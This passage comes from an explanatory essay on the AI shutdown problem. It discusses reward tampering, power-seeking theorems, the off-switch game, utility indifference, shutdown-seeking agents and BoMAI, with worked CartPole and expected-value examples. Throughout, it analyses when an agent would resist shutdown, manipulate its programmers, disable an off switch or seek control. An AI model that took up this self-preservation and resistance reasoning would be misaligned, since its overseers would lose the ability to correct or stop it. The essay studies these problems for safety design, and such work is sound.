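The agent might instead treat its past rewards as evidence, since they may have measured something that continues after a shutdown. In 2022 Cohen, Hutter and Osborne used rival hypotheses about reward to argue that advanced agents would interfere with their own rewards. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* explains the argument with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. The agent sees the number through a camera and receives it as its reward.

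Every past reward has matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw. An agent without strong built-in convictions should therefore take seriously both the hypothesis that its reward is the number on the box and the hypothesis that it is the number the camera sees. It can test them by putting paper with a different number between the box and the camera. It will then receive the number on the paper as its reward, which refutes the hypothesis about the box. From then on, it tries to maximise the number the camera sees.

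An agent in CartPole could also form rival hypotheses about what its reward tracks, and these imply different values for shutdown. Suppose the pole has never fallen and the agent has received +1 on every step. The table lists some of these hypotheses and the value of a final shutdown under each, assuming that γ is 0.99 and that whatever the reward was tracking still counts once per step.

| What the +1 may have been tracking | What happens after the shutdown | Value of the shutdown |
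|---|---|---|
| A number that the program passes to the agent | The program passes nothing | None, or 0 by convention |
| A number in a file on the disk | The file still contains +1 | 100 |
| A number in a file that other programs can use | Another program replaces it with 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Whether some program is balancing a pole | Another program takes over and never fails | 100 |

The file that ends up containing 1,000 works like a Pac-Man heaven, except that the agent has no false beliefs about an afterlife. It correctly predicts that it will never run again, but it values what happens to the file. If the other program wrote −1,000 instead, the agent would have a reason to avoid shutdown.

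The agent can rule out some of these accounts the same way it ruled out the box. It could change the number in the file and see whether its reward changed too. But no experiment can show that the file would still count after the agent had stopped, since the agent would have to receive the result as a reward. Two hypotheses that differ only in what they predict after the last reward will always fit the agent's evidence equally well.

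The argument about the camera also depends on how the agent values what follows its last reward. According to The Conversation, the agent would want to use all the energy it could get to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans. This assumes that a broken camera is worth less than one that sees a 1. That is true if the box displays numbers from 0 to 1 and the agent counts a missing number as 0. If the box displayed numbers from −1 to 0, the same convention would make a broken camera as good as the best number on the box. The agent can't learn from the experiment with the paper which convention to use.

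### Comparing death with life

Philosophers have a much older version of this disagreement. Epicurus wrote in his *Letter to Menoeceus* that death is nothing to us, because as long as we exist death is not here, and once it is here we don't exist. Pavelich (2020), in *Is it Possible to be Better Off Dead?*, defends this argument and points out that it also implies death can't benefit the person who dies, since nobody is left to receive the benefit.

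Pavelich's argument depends on the difference between a value of zero and no value. To say that one outcome is better for someone than another, we have to compare how they fare in each. Someone who no longer exists doesn't fare at all, not even neutrally, so we can't make the comparison. In the puzzle about the agent, this corresponds to leaving x blank, and Pavelich would say that writing zero there mistakes the absence of a state for a neutral state.

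The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in 1970 that death is bad because it deprives us of the good things a longer life would have contained. The loss need not occur at any particular time, and we need not be aware of it. If a relative steals an inheritance you never knew about, you are still worse off. Pavelich answers that only someone who exists can be deprived of anything. He imagines a woman who is losing her sight while reading a detective novel. Blindness would thwart her wish to know the ending. But if she dies before the last chapter, he argues, the wish disappears with her, so nothing thwarts it.

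Both sides take death to be the end, and Pavelich explicitly sets aside any afterlife. Their disagreement is about how to value death. A believer who expects heaven or hell disagrees with them about what happens after it.

Nagel's account has a close counterpart in reinforcement learning. We can compare a game of 200 steps with a game of 50 by adding up the rewards in each. If each step earns +1, the shorter game yields 150 fewer points. This is a better argument for treating shutdown as a loss than imagining the agent in a place without rewards, because it makes no claim about what the agent receives after the game ends.

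But the argument works only if each step counts as a gain. Under CartPole's alternative reward, a game that stops before the pole falls gets the highest possible total, however early it stops. Nagel can start from the premise that life is good, but CartPole's reward only makes keeping the pole up better than dropping it. It doesn't determine whether either is better than having no game at all.

### Preferences about the outside world

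A person can also compare futures with and without them by what happens to their family and friends. Pavelich accepts this but sets it aside because it concerns what is good for other people. An agent with goals about the world can get its x the same way.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) suggests how to build an agent that makes such comparisons. Ideally, the agent would calculate utility from the actual state of the world, but it can't access that directly, so designers usually have it use its observations. The paper proposes using the agent's learned model of the world instead. The agent receives no observations after shutdown, but its model can represent a room in which its computer is off, and the agent can calculate the utility of that room like any other.

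Suppose an agent's goal is for a real pole in a laboratory to be standing at the end of the day, and it estimates a 0.95 probability of success if it stays on. If someone switches it off and nobody takes over, the pole falls, so the agent has reason to stay on. If a newer controller would take over and succeed with a probability of 0.99, the agent has reason to allow the shutdown. The agent can make this choice without any view about what being off is like, and adding a constant to the utility of every outcome, including those in which it is off, would not change the choice.

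This answers the question for an agent that already has such a preference, but CartPole's reward doesn't determine which preference an agent has. An agent could earn the same rewards in the game whether it wants poles to stand, wants the program to record high scores, or wants to be the one balancing the pole. If a better controller is waiting to take over, an agent with either of the first two preferences has reason to accept shutdown, while an agent with the third has reason to avoid it.

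## Should an agent that values its survival resist shutdown?

An agent that wants to be the one balancing the pole loses something in a final shutdown, but it may still have no reason to resist. Resistance can fail, and the agent may lose more by trying than it could gain. Whether it has reason to resist also depends on whether it values survival in itself or only as a way to get something else.

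### Survival as a goal and as a means

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes an agent whose only goal is survival. The agent's program is part of its environment, so the environment can rewrite the program. At each step, the agent gets a utility of 1 if its program is unchanged from the start and 0 otherwise. It chooses the actions with the highest expected total utility over a fixed number of future steps.

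Survival in this sense means keeping the same code, which doesn't always require staying on. A power cut leaves the program on a computer's disk unchanged. If the agent counted the steps it spent stored on the disk, it would have reason to prevent an upgrade, which would change its code, but not a power cut. In Ring and Orseau's model, an agent that keeps its code also stays on, because an outside device always runs whatever code it finds.

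The survival agent can also become very cautious. Suppose it suspects that an action deletes its program for one step, and that the program then returns. Ring and Orseau argue that once the agent considers this likely enough, it never tries the action again, so it can't find out whether the action has become safe. The agent would lose only one step by trying it, but no possible gain would make up for that loss.

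Omohundro (2008) gives a well-known argument that agents with other goals will value survival as a means to those goals. His example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he explained that the robot has strong reason to prevent being turned off, because it would then play no more chess. His shorter version of the argument, in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), includes the condition that being off means playing no chess.

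If survival stops serving a robot's goal, the robot loses its reason to survive. A robot that wants to win one particular game no longer needs to survive once it has won. A robot that scores −1 for each defeat and expects to lose most of its games would do better to stop playing. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions that if two AIs have the same goals, the less capable one may destroy itself to let the more capable one take control.

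An agent that values survival only as a means can behave exactly like one that values only survival. Ring and Orseau imagine a reinforcement-learning agent, with rewards between 0 and 1, that can rewrite its own observations through a "delusion box". The agent uses it to set its reward to 1 on every step, and can then lose reward only by losing the program that controls the box. They argue that in a simplified case, where the only other possible program makes the box output 0, the agent's best behaviour is identical to that of an agent that values only survival.

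This wouldn't hold if the rewards ran from −1 to 0. The agent would then set the box to 0, which the other program also outputs, so it would lose nothing by being replaced.

### When resistance is worth its cost

Let V_on be the value the agent expects if it stays on and V_off the value if it goes off. Suppose an attempt to prevent the shutdown works with probability p and has an expected cost of c. An agent that complies gets V_off. An agent that resists gets

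p × V_on + (1 − p) × V_off − c,

so it should resist only if

p × (V_on − V_off) > c.

If staying on is worth 100, being off is worth 0 and resisting shutdown has a 5 per cent chance of working, trying to resist has an expected value of 5. The agent should comply if it would lose more than that by trying, perhaps because it has to neglect the pole.

Even an agent that cares only about survival can have reason to comply. Suppose it tries to maximize the expected number of days it runs over the next 1,000. A researcher wants to switch it off for 10 days of repairs, and there is a 95 per cent chance that she will switch it on again. If it complies, it expects to run for 0.95 × 990, or 940.5 days. If it resists, it has a 20 per cent chance of running for all 1,000 days. But if it fails, the researcher trusts it less, and the chance that she switches it on again falls to 50 per cent, which leaves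 it with an expected 495 days. If it resists, it therefore expects to run for 0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 495, or 596 days.

This agent complies because resisting would probably fail. With the same values, it should resist if its chance of success were above about 88 per cent. If the shutdown were final and resisting did not reduce its running time, it should resist however small its chance of success, because complying would be worth 0.

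Other values can give an agent reason to comply even when resistance is sure to succeed. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that money would help with many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. For an agent with similar scruples, c is high when resistance means deceiving or hurting someone.

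In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow likewise distinguishes what would be valuable to have from what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, given the time it would take and the chance of failure. Some people reply that a superintelligent agent would face much smaller downsides. Gallow answers that a downside is something the agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about its desires. Greater ability could still raise p, which would make resistance more attractive to an agent that has little to lose by trying.

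### Counting the reward functions that favour staying on

Even if we don't know an agent's goal, we can ask whether most goals would give it reason to avoid shutdown. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves theorems about this for ideal maximisers.

A small example illustrates the main idea. An agent stands at a fork. The left path leads to an off state that it can never leave. The right path leads to a room with n doors, each opening onto a different final state where the agent would stay forever. The agent maximises its long-run average reward, so rewards along the way don't matter. We don't know its reward function, so we draw a reward for each of the n + 1 final states, independently and from the same continuous distribution.

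The best policy goes to the final state with the highest reward. There are n + 1 final states, one behind each of the n doors plus the off state, and each is equally likely to have the highest reward. The best policy therefore avoids the off state with probability n/(n + 1), which is 50 per cent with one door, 75 per cent with three and 99 per cent with 99. The agent does not need a desire to survive, because the state with the highest reward is probably behind one of the doors.

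Turner and colleagues avoid the need for random draws by taking a single reward function and considering every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. For example, rewards of 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to the off state and two others in six ways. The off state gets the 3 in two of them, and the agent has reason to avoid shutdown in the other four.

Corollary 6.14 of "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" covers any state where an agent can stay forever, provided that it could also reach another such state. At least as many shuffles of the rewards among states favour ending up somewhere else as favour ending up there. An agent might pass through an ordinary state of this kind on its way elsewhere, but it can't leave an off state, so to end up elsewhere it must never enter the off state.

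They apply this argument to Pac-Man. If a ghost on the left is about to catch the player, going left leads to a single "game over" state, while other directions leave thousands of possible outcomes open. The argument uses the game's rules of movement but not its score. Most of the reward functions that favour staying alive are very different from Pac-Man's own.

Turner and colleagues also define a state's power as, roughly, the average reward per step that an ideal maximiser could get from then on, averaged over the possible reward functions. If every reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, an off state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can choose either of two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. Staying on therefore counts as seeking power, even if it only preserves a choice between two rooms.

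### A fixed reward for being off

In these examples, the off state has a reward that we draw or shuffle like any other. But a designer who adds an off state to a task can choose its reward. Suppose the designer fixes it at z, and each of the other n final states has a probability q of being worth z or less. The best policy goes to the off state only if all n of them are, so it avoids the off state with probability

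1 − qⁿ.

The table gives the probability that the best policy avoids the off state, with every reward that isn't fixed drawn evenly from its range.

| Other final states | Off drawn like the rest | Off fixed at 0, others from −1 to 1 | Off fixed at 0.9, others from 0 to 1 | Off fixed at 0, others from −1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| 3 | 75% | 88% | 27% | 0% |
| 10 | 91% | 99.9% | 65% | 0% |
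| 100 | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 0% |

More alternatives make the agent more likely to avoid the off state, unless none of them can be worth more than being off. In the last column, the agent should go to the off state no matter how many doors there are. Adding 1 to the other rewards in that column would reverse this, as the break-even condition implies. The shuffling argument can't settle these cases, because a shuffle would move the off state's fixed reward to another state.

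### From ideal maximisers to trained agents

Trained agents are rarely ideal maximisers. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extend the theory to many ways of making decisions, including some that are far from optimal. Their results depend on the decision-maker being retargetable, meaning roughly that changing its settings can redirect it towards different outcomes. If one option leads to more of those outcomes than another, more of the settings make the decision-maker choose it.

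Krakovna and Kramár (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider an agent that must choose in a new situation whether to shut down. Many reward functions fit the rewards it received in training, but they may assign different rewards to states that never came up in training. They show that, under some assumptions, we can redirect the agent away from shutdown by swapping the reward of the shutdown state with that of a state the agent can keep returning to. This swap doesn't change any reward the agent received in training.

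For example, suppose the shutdown state gives a reward of 200 once, and the other state gives 1 on every step. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the other state is worth 100, so the agent should shut down. If the two rewards are swapped, shutdown is worth 1 and the other state is worth 20,000. When both rewards are positive, shutdown is better only if its reward is more than 100 times the other, so swapping the rewards then always makes the other state better. The discount factor has to be high enough for the repeated reward to matter.

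This comparison relies on positive rewards. If both states give −1, the agent's total is −1 for shutdown and −100 for the other state, and swapping the two states' rewards changes nothing. The shutdown state has its own reward here, but the agent collects it only once, so every later step again counts as zero.

The argument also depends on what the training covered. If an agent never experienced a final shutdown in training, reward functions that assign different rewards to shutdown can fit that training equally well. This doesn't tell us how likely training is to produce a reward function that favours staying on.

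### Random desires and Russian roulette

Gallow reaches a more limited conclusion from similar assumptions. He imagines a superintelligent agent with random desires. Our estimate of how much it values an outcome is the same for every outcome, the true value is as likely to be above that estimate as below it by the same amount, and learning how much it values one outcome gives us no information about the others. Given any two acts in a one-off decision, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either.

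Suppose that one act leads to shutdown and the other keeps the agent on, with a lottery picking one of 99 outcomes for it. On Gallow's assumptions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either act. If the agent can instead choose among the 99 outcomes itself, it compares shutdown with the best of them, and there is a 99 per cent chance that it prefers to stay on if we draw the values of all 100 outcomes in the same way. The bias towards staying on comes from the later choice, and Gallow agrees that random desires are biased towards acts that lead to more choices.

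He denies that this is a bias towards survival. In one of his examples, an agent can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which kills it one time in six. If it survives roulette, it faces the same choice again. An agent with random desires is much more likely to prefer roulette, because roulette may lead to many more decisions and the safe option leads to none.

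Gallow also finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. This may favour shutdown, since keeping a novel and disruptive agent running could make the future harder to predict. But even the act with the best chance of being the one the agent should choose may not have a high chance. In a one-off choice between three acts, each has at least a 25 per cent chance.

### Dreamland and the trouble with counting

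Thorstad's main objection to the theorems is to how they count states. Suppose an agent can go to an off state or to one of three other final states, so it has a 75 per cent probability of avoiding the off state. Now suppose the off state is replaced with Dreamland, a network of 97 states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave. By the same reasoning, the best policy now has a 97 per cent probability of entering Dreamland.

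If defenders of the theorems accept this, designers could deal with the danger by building a Dreamland. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are much the same, they can no longer treat each state's reward as a separate draw. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply but thinks it undermines the original argument, because the agent would then treat Dreamland much like a single off state.

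The reply seems right, so n depends on what the agent cares about. If every dream state has the same reward, Dreamland has a one-in-four chance of being best. If the agent also sees no difference between the three other states, Dreamland's chance rises to one in two. An agent that cares about the outside world may treat "off" as many different outcomes, such as another program taking over or the laboratory closing. If the agent can act before shutdown to influence which of these happens, being off gives it options too.

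Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about a particular agent by shuffling its rewards. An agent that values being off at 3 and everything else at 2 or less should shut down, even if staying on would be best under most shuffles of those values. He compares this with his own attitude to an old lady trying to cross the street. He values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. A crime would have the highest value in three quarters of the possible shuffles, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become a criminal.

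Turner and colleagues accept part of this, noting that some shuffles may be more likely than others in practice and that designers usually try to specify a good reward. Counting shuffles gives us a probability only if we have reason to treat them as equally likely. We have little reason to do so if the designer chose the reward for being off, and more if training left that reward undetermined.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that there is some truth in the idea that power serves most goals, but that it often doesn't help us predict behaviour, because in many situations we can't rank an agent's options by how much power they give. The paper argues that predictions are more reliable when agents may be able to gain absolute or nearly absolute power. If so, the theorems should be more useful for predicting the behaviour of an agent that could permanently escape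 human control than of one that can only hide a single off switch.

### Resisting shutdown to protect a goal

People sometimes switch a system off in order to change it, so an agent might resist shutdown to keep its goals as they are. Gallow finds some support for this. Suppose an agent can choose between a and b with its present desires, but would certainly choose a with new ones. If it keeps its desires, it gets whichever of the two outcomes it now prefers. If it doesn't, it gets a third outcome, in which it has new desires and chooses a. If we draw the values of the three outcomes at random from the same distribution, the probability that it should keep its desires is two thirds.

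*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) rejects the general claim that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals. The paper argues that giving up a goal isn't a failure to take the means to a goal the agent has, because the agent no longer has that goal. Omohundro's argument concerns the earlier decision, when the agent still has its old goal. A chess robot can foresee that it will play less chess with a new goal, which is a bad result by its current values.

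Even if the timing argument succeeds, it doesn't show that agents have no reason to survive. A chess robot that lets someone switch it off may want to play chess up to the last moment, in which case it loses the means to its goal while still having the goal. The argument would remove a reason to resist changes, including a shutdown for retraining, but it wouldn't affect Omohundro's point about a final shutdown.

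### The off-switch game

Uncertainty about its goal can give a robot a positive reason to leave its off switch alone. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this with a robot whose goal is to satisfy a human's preferences, though it doesn't know exactly what they are. The robot can act at once and bypass the human, for example by disabling its off switch. It can also switch itself off, or defer by telling the human what it plans to do and letting her decide whether to switch it off.

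Suppose the robot's plan is worth +10 to the human with a probability of 0.6 and −10 with a probability of 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot defers to a human who knows the plan's value, she lets the plan go ahead when it is worth +10 and switches the robot off when it is worth −10. Deferring is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0, or 6. This is 4 more than acting at once, because the human switches the robot off only when the plan would do harm.

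Now suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad, and the robot assigns probability q to the plan being good. Acting is worth 20q − 10 and deferring is worth 10q − 10e. Deferring is better when q is below 1 − e, so the robot should defer when it is less confident in its plan than in her judgement. The table assumes that e is 5 per cent.

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Acting at once | Deferring |
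|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8.0 | 8.5 |
| 95% | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.4 |

A robot that becomes more certain can therefore lose its reason to defer. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics, for any beliefs it might have and any pattern of human mistakes. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the robot estimates the human's utilities from information she sends about her preferences. If she is fully rational, the robot never disables the switch. If she isn't, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants.

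The robot in the game places no value on its own survival. Suppose it also gains s if it stays on. With the original numbers and a human who never makes mistakes, acting is worth 2 + s, and deferring is worth 6 + 0.6s because she leaves the robot on 60 per cent of the time. The robot should defer as long as s is less than 10, so it can value its survival almost as much as the success of its plan and still have reason to defer.

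### Wrong beliefs and private information

Carey (2018) objects that this reason to defer can disappear if the designers misspecify the robot's beliefs about human preferences. Suppose the plan has a 40 per cent chance of doing harm, but a programming error makes the robot certain that the plan is good. It then expects to gain nothing by deferring. If it also believes that the human makes mistakes 5 per cent of the time, it expects 10 from acting and 9.5 from deferring, so it has reason to bypass her. If she reached for the switch, the robot would still be certain that the plan was good, because it would take her action for one of her mistakes.

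In a partially observable version of the game, the human and the robot each know something the other doesn't. The robot can then have reason to bypass the human even if neither makes a mistake. Suppose the robot plans to delete some old files. It knows whether a backup exists, and the human knows whether anyone still needs the files. The four combinations are equally likely.

| | Nobody needs the files | Someone needs the files |
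|---|---|---|
| Backup exists | +10 | +4 |
| No backup | +10 | −20 |

Suppose at first that the robot always defers. If somebody needs the files, she expects the deletion to be worth the average of 4 and −20, which is −8, so she switches the robot off. If nobody needs them, she lets it go ahead. When there is a backup, the robot expects 5 from deferring and 7 from deleting the files without deferring, so it has reason to bypass her. When there is no backup, it expects 5 from deferring and −5 from acting, so it should defer. The robot should therefore bypass her half the time, even though she is fully rational and they want the same thing. If it could tell her about the backup, she would let it delete the files whenever there was one, and deferring in those cases would also be worth 7.

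## Can a reward leave the agent neutral about when it is shut down?

An agent is neutral about shutdown if being off has the same value for it as carrying on. In CartPole, the penalty agent loses a point only when the pole falls. If it is certain never to drop the pole, carrying on is worth 0, so it is neutral when being shut down is also worth 0. It is neutral in this case only by luck. A designer would want an agent to be neutral in every state, including ones nobody planned for, and still do its job.

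### Why a fixed payment fails

CartPole's default reward is +1 per step. With γ at 0.99, continuing to play is worth 100 if the agent can balance the pole forever, 86.6 if the pole will fall on step 200, and 1 if it will fall on the next step. If the designer adds an "off" state worth 86.6, the agent has reason to prevent shutdown when the pole is steady and to shut itself down when the pole is about to fall. No single value for the "off" state makes the agent neutral in all three cases, because continuing is worth a different amount in each.

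Adding a constant to every reward in the game doesn't make the agent neutral about shutdown in every state, because the constant changes the value of playing on by more in a long episode than in a short one. A constant that makes the agent neutral in one state leaves it with a preference in another. The exception is −1, which makes every reward 0. The agent is then neutral in every state, but it also has no reason to keep the pole up.

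Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) prove in *Corrigibility* that giving an agent a fixed utility for shutting down can give it reason to influence whether it is told to shut down. In their model, the agent acts once, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. It receives the fixed utility for shutting down after a press. The agent has reason to make a press less likely if this utility is too low, even if doing so somewhat sets back its ordinary goal (Theorem 1), and more likely if the utility is too high (Theorem 2).

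For example, suppose that normal operation is worth 100 and the programmers press the button half the time. The agent can manipulate them into pressing it only 10 per cent of the time, or 90 per cent of the time, but either manipulation lowers the value of normal operation to 98. The agent has reason to prevent presses if the reward for shutdown is below 95.5, and to cause them if it is above 100.5. Between these figures, the agent does better by not manipulating the programmers. The range narrows towards 100 as manipulation takes less away from the value of normal operation, and it moves whenever the agent's prospects change. Soares and colleagues mention an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery, which gives it a reason to prevent its shutdown.

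### Paying the agent what it would have earned

Designers can instead match the reward for shutdown to the value of continuing to run. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines an AI that people can blow up if it turns against them. The AI has reason to take control of the detonator, or of the person holding it. Armstrong proposes correcting the AI's utility function in the worlds where the explosives go off. For each history up to the event that triggers them, the correction subtracts the average utility of the worlds with an explosion and adds the average utility of the worlds without one. The two averages are then equal, so the AI gains nothing by changing the odds of an explosion. The designers don't need to understand the rest of its utility function.

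In CartPole, the compensating reward for a shutdown would equal the value of the state in which it happens. The table gives this value under both of the game's reward functions.

| State when the power goes off | Payment under the default reward | Payment if only a fall counts, at −1 |
|---|---|---|
| The pole would never have fallen | 100 | 0 |
| It would have fallen on step 200 | 86.6 | −0.135 |
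| It would have fallen on the next step | 1 | −1 |

Suppose the pole would fall on step 200, but someone turns off the computer after step 50. Under the default reward, the agent has collected a discounted total of 39.5. It then receives a compensating reward of 77.9 for the 150 missing steps, which is worth 47.1 when discounted to the start of the episode. The total is 86.6, the same as if it had played on, so the superhuman player has no reason to hypnotise the researcher into using the switch or leaving it alone. This holds whichever reward the designer chose, because the compensating reward changes too if, for example, the designer adds a constant to every reward.

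A learning algorithm already uses this number when it records an interruption as a truncation. A compensated agent also uses the number when it foresees a final shutdown, so it no longer values being off at 0.

Soares and colleagues adapt compensation to their own model. They prove that the resulting agent shuts down after its shutdown button is pressed, and that it won't give up any progress toward its ordinary goal just to make a press more or less likely.

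### What compensation leaves out

For the same reason, the agent won't give up any reward to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues imagine that it is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. If making the machines stop when someone presses the button takes even slightly more effort, the agent has reason to leave that feature out. A penalty for failing to stop doesn't help, because the compensation cancels it out.

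Suppose the off switch in CartPole has a cable that rubs against the cart, and cutting it would raise the value of the game from 95 to 96. The designer has set a penalty of 1,000 for a failed shutdown. If the agent cuts the cable and someone then presses the switch, the reward given after the press offsets the penalty and brings the total to 96. The agent therefore has reason to cut the cable, because it expects 96 instead of 95 whether or not anyone presses the switch.

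The agent in this model also behaves as if it were certain that nobody will press the button, which can lead it to press the button itself. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. It could also build a mechanical arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the reward it gets when the button is pressed, which is the average over the unpressed cases, is 10. The agent then expects 10 however the coin lands. An agent that can't reach the button might decide to do damage whenever things go badly, so that the programmers press it.

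The reward given at shutdown in the CartPole table doesn't have this fault, because it depends on the state at that moment. By the time the arm moves, the coin has already landed tails, so the reward is 0. Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might solve the coin problem, but they consider the neglected button harder to fix. They add that Armstrong's own version avoids that failure but still makes agents act as if they had false beliefs and take bad gambles.

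Someone also has to work out the compensating reward. Armstrong thinks an AI would be much better than people at sorting possible worlds into the right groups, but warns that leaving this to the AI is potentially dangerous. It may also be unclear what should count as shutting down. If an agent is halfway through constructing a building, stopping every machine at once could endanger people nearby, while dismantling the building could require parts of the agent to run for days.

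### Making shutdown the goal

Some designs make the agent prefer being shut down instead of leaving it neutral. Martin and colleagues proved that an ideal maximiser with only negative rewards seeks death, and they suggest using this as a tripwire, a mechanism that stops an AI when it becomes too capable. The agent would destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so, instead of improving itself further. Designers wouldn't have to specify a forbidden act, which a clever agent might find a way around. Martin and colleagues admit that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a significant design challenge.

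Such an agent may also be of little use. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) argues that it would shut itself down instead of doing its tasks. In response, Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose putting obstacles between the agent and its off button. For example, the button might be in a safe with a cryptographic lock, which people open in exchange for completed tasks. An agent that can't break the lock has reason to do the tasks. If it learns to hack, it will open the safe and switch itself off.

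Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step while it runs, with a discount factor γ of 0.99, and being off is worth 0. It can finish a task in 20 steps, after which people let it shut down, or spend 500 steps breaking the lock that keeps it from shutting itself down. It loses 18.2 discounted points if it does the task and 99.3 if it breaks the lock, so it should do the task. If it becomes able to break the lock in 5 steps, it loses only 4.9 points that way and should break the lock. The designers would then know from the early shutdown that it had learned to hack.

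Soares and colleagues object that the agent may do something harmful on purpose so that people switch it off. If it can alarm them enough to do so within 3 steps, it loses only 3.0 points, much less than it would lose by doing the task. Goldstein and Robinson reply that designers can delay shutdown when the agent misbehaves. They might cut its computing power until it can barely function, but leave it running for a while. With 50 such steps added, the agent would lose 41.3 points by misbehaving, so it should go back to the task.

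Goldstein and Robinson also argue that designers could learn from a failure. If an agent meant to draw cute animals draws disturbing ones to get itself turned off, its designers can change the arrangement and try again. This works as long as people can recover from the trouble the agent causes. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, point out that an agent might also try to make sure nobody could ever turn it back on, and do serious harm while trying. Goldstein and Robinson consider a related case, in which an agent fears that a failed attempt to shut down would be its last chance, and so has a motive to disempower humanity first. They think the agent would do better to make a reasonable attempt at shutting down, since people might block it if it tried to take power.

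A second advantage they claim is that a shutdown-seeking agent has less reason to keep securing its goal after reaching it. An AI that wants at least a thousand paperclips can never be sure it has made them, so it has reason to keep counting and to make spares, whereas an AI that has shut down can't do anything more. They also expect the goal to be easier to train than compensation, because a designer can reward the agent whenever it presses a shutdown button, while compensation requires an exact balance between two goals. But they note that the agent might come to value pressing the button rather than shutting down, which would give it reason to disconnect the button so that it could keep pressing it.

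### Rewards that stop with the episode

An agent that counts only the rewards of the current episode has nothing to lose from a shutdown after the episode ends. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe a theoretical agent built on this idea, called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages, types replies and gives it a reward at each step. When the operator opens the door, the episode ends before any information can leave the room. By the time BoMAI's actions can affect the outside world, it has already received every reward it is trying to maximise. It therefore has no reason to seek power outside, or to stop people from switching it off between episodes.

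BoMAI isn't neutral about a shutdown during an episode. If the operator leaves early, BoMAI receives 0 for each remaining step. With 30 steps left and an expected reward of 0.8 per step, it would lose an expected reward of 24, so it has reason to persuade the operator to stay. The time limit on every episode caps what it can gain this way. If rewards instead ranged from −1 to 0, BoMAI would have reason to make the operator leave.

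The argument also assumes that BoMAI doesn't expect outside events to affect its reward. BoMAI might suspect that its reward is the value in a computer's memory cell rather than the number the operator types, and try to trick her into starting something outside that would later change the cell. As with the magic box, past rewards may fit both hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues therefore give BoMAI a prior that favours models that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. They assume that any accurate model with a route from BoMAI's actions through the outside world to its reward needs more memory than the true model. Given this assumption, they prove that as the prior penalises memory more heavily, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only models without such a route approaches 1.

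The theorem covers only what happens eventually. Nobody could run BoMAI, because it would have to simulate the whole world alongside many alternatives. A practical version would also need a suitable episode length, and there may be none that is long enough for the agent to be useful and short enough to be safe. Thornley and colleagues raise this problem for a related proposal, an agent that wants to shut down after a set time.

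### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

Compensation tries to find the right number for every shutdown. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes an agent that doesn't compare early and late shutdowns on a single scale at all. A trajectory here is one complete course of states and actions, ending in shutdown. Thornley's condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), has two parts:

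- The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
- The agent has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

"Preference" describes only what the agent does. The agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and it lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random.

Lacking a preference in this way differs from ordinary indifference. Suppose the agent can collect 1 or 2 coins in a short trajectory, or 3 coins in a long one. Under POST, it can prefer 2 coins to 1 in the short trajectory, but it must lack a preference between either of these and the long trajectory. No assignment of values can represent this, because if the long trajectory were worth exactly as much as the short one with 1 coin, it would be worth less than the short one with 2. The agent's preferences are therefore incomplete, with a separate ranking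 for each length. Thornley and colleagues point out that the theorems in "The Shutdown Problem" and "Corrigibility" don't apply to such an agent, because they assume complete preferences.

POST also makes offsets harmless, because a constant added to every step can't change which of two equally long trajectories the agent prefers. But POST doesn't fit CartPole's default reward if the agent is shut down when the pole falls. Every 200-step trajectory then earns the same 200 points, so an agent that compares only trajectories of equal length has no reason to balance the pole. The designer would have to separate falling from shutdown, perhaps by using the textbook's endless version of the task, with a penalty for each fall. The agent could then prefer a 200-step trajectory with one fall to one of the same length with five.

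### From certain trajectories to gambles

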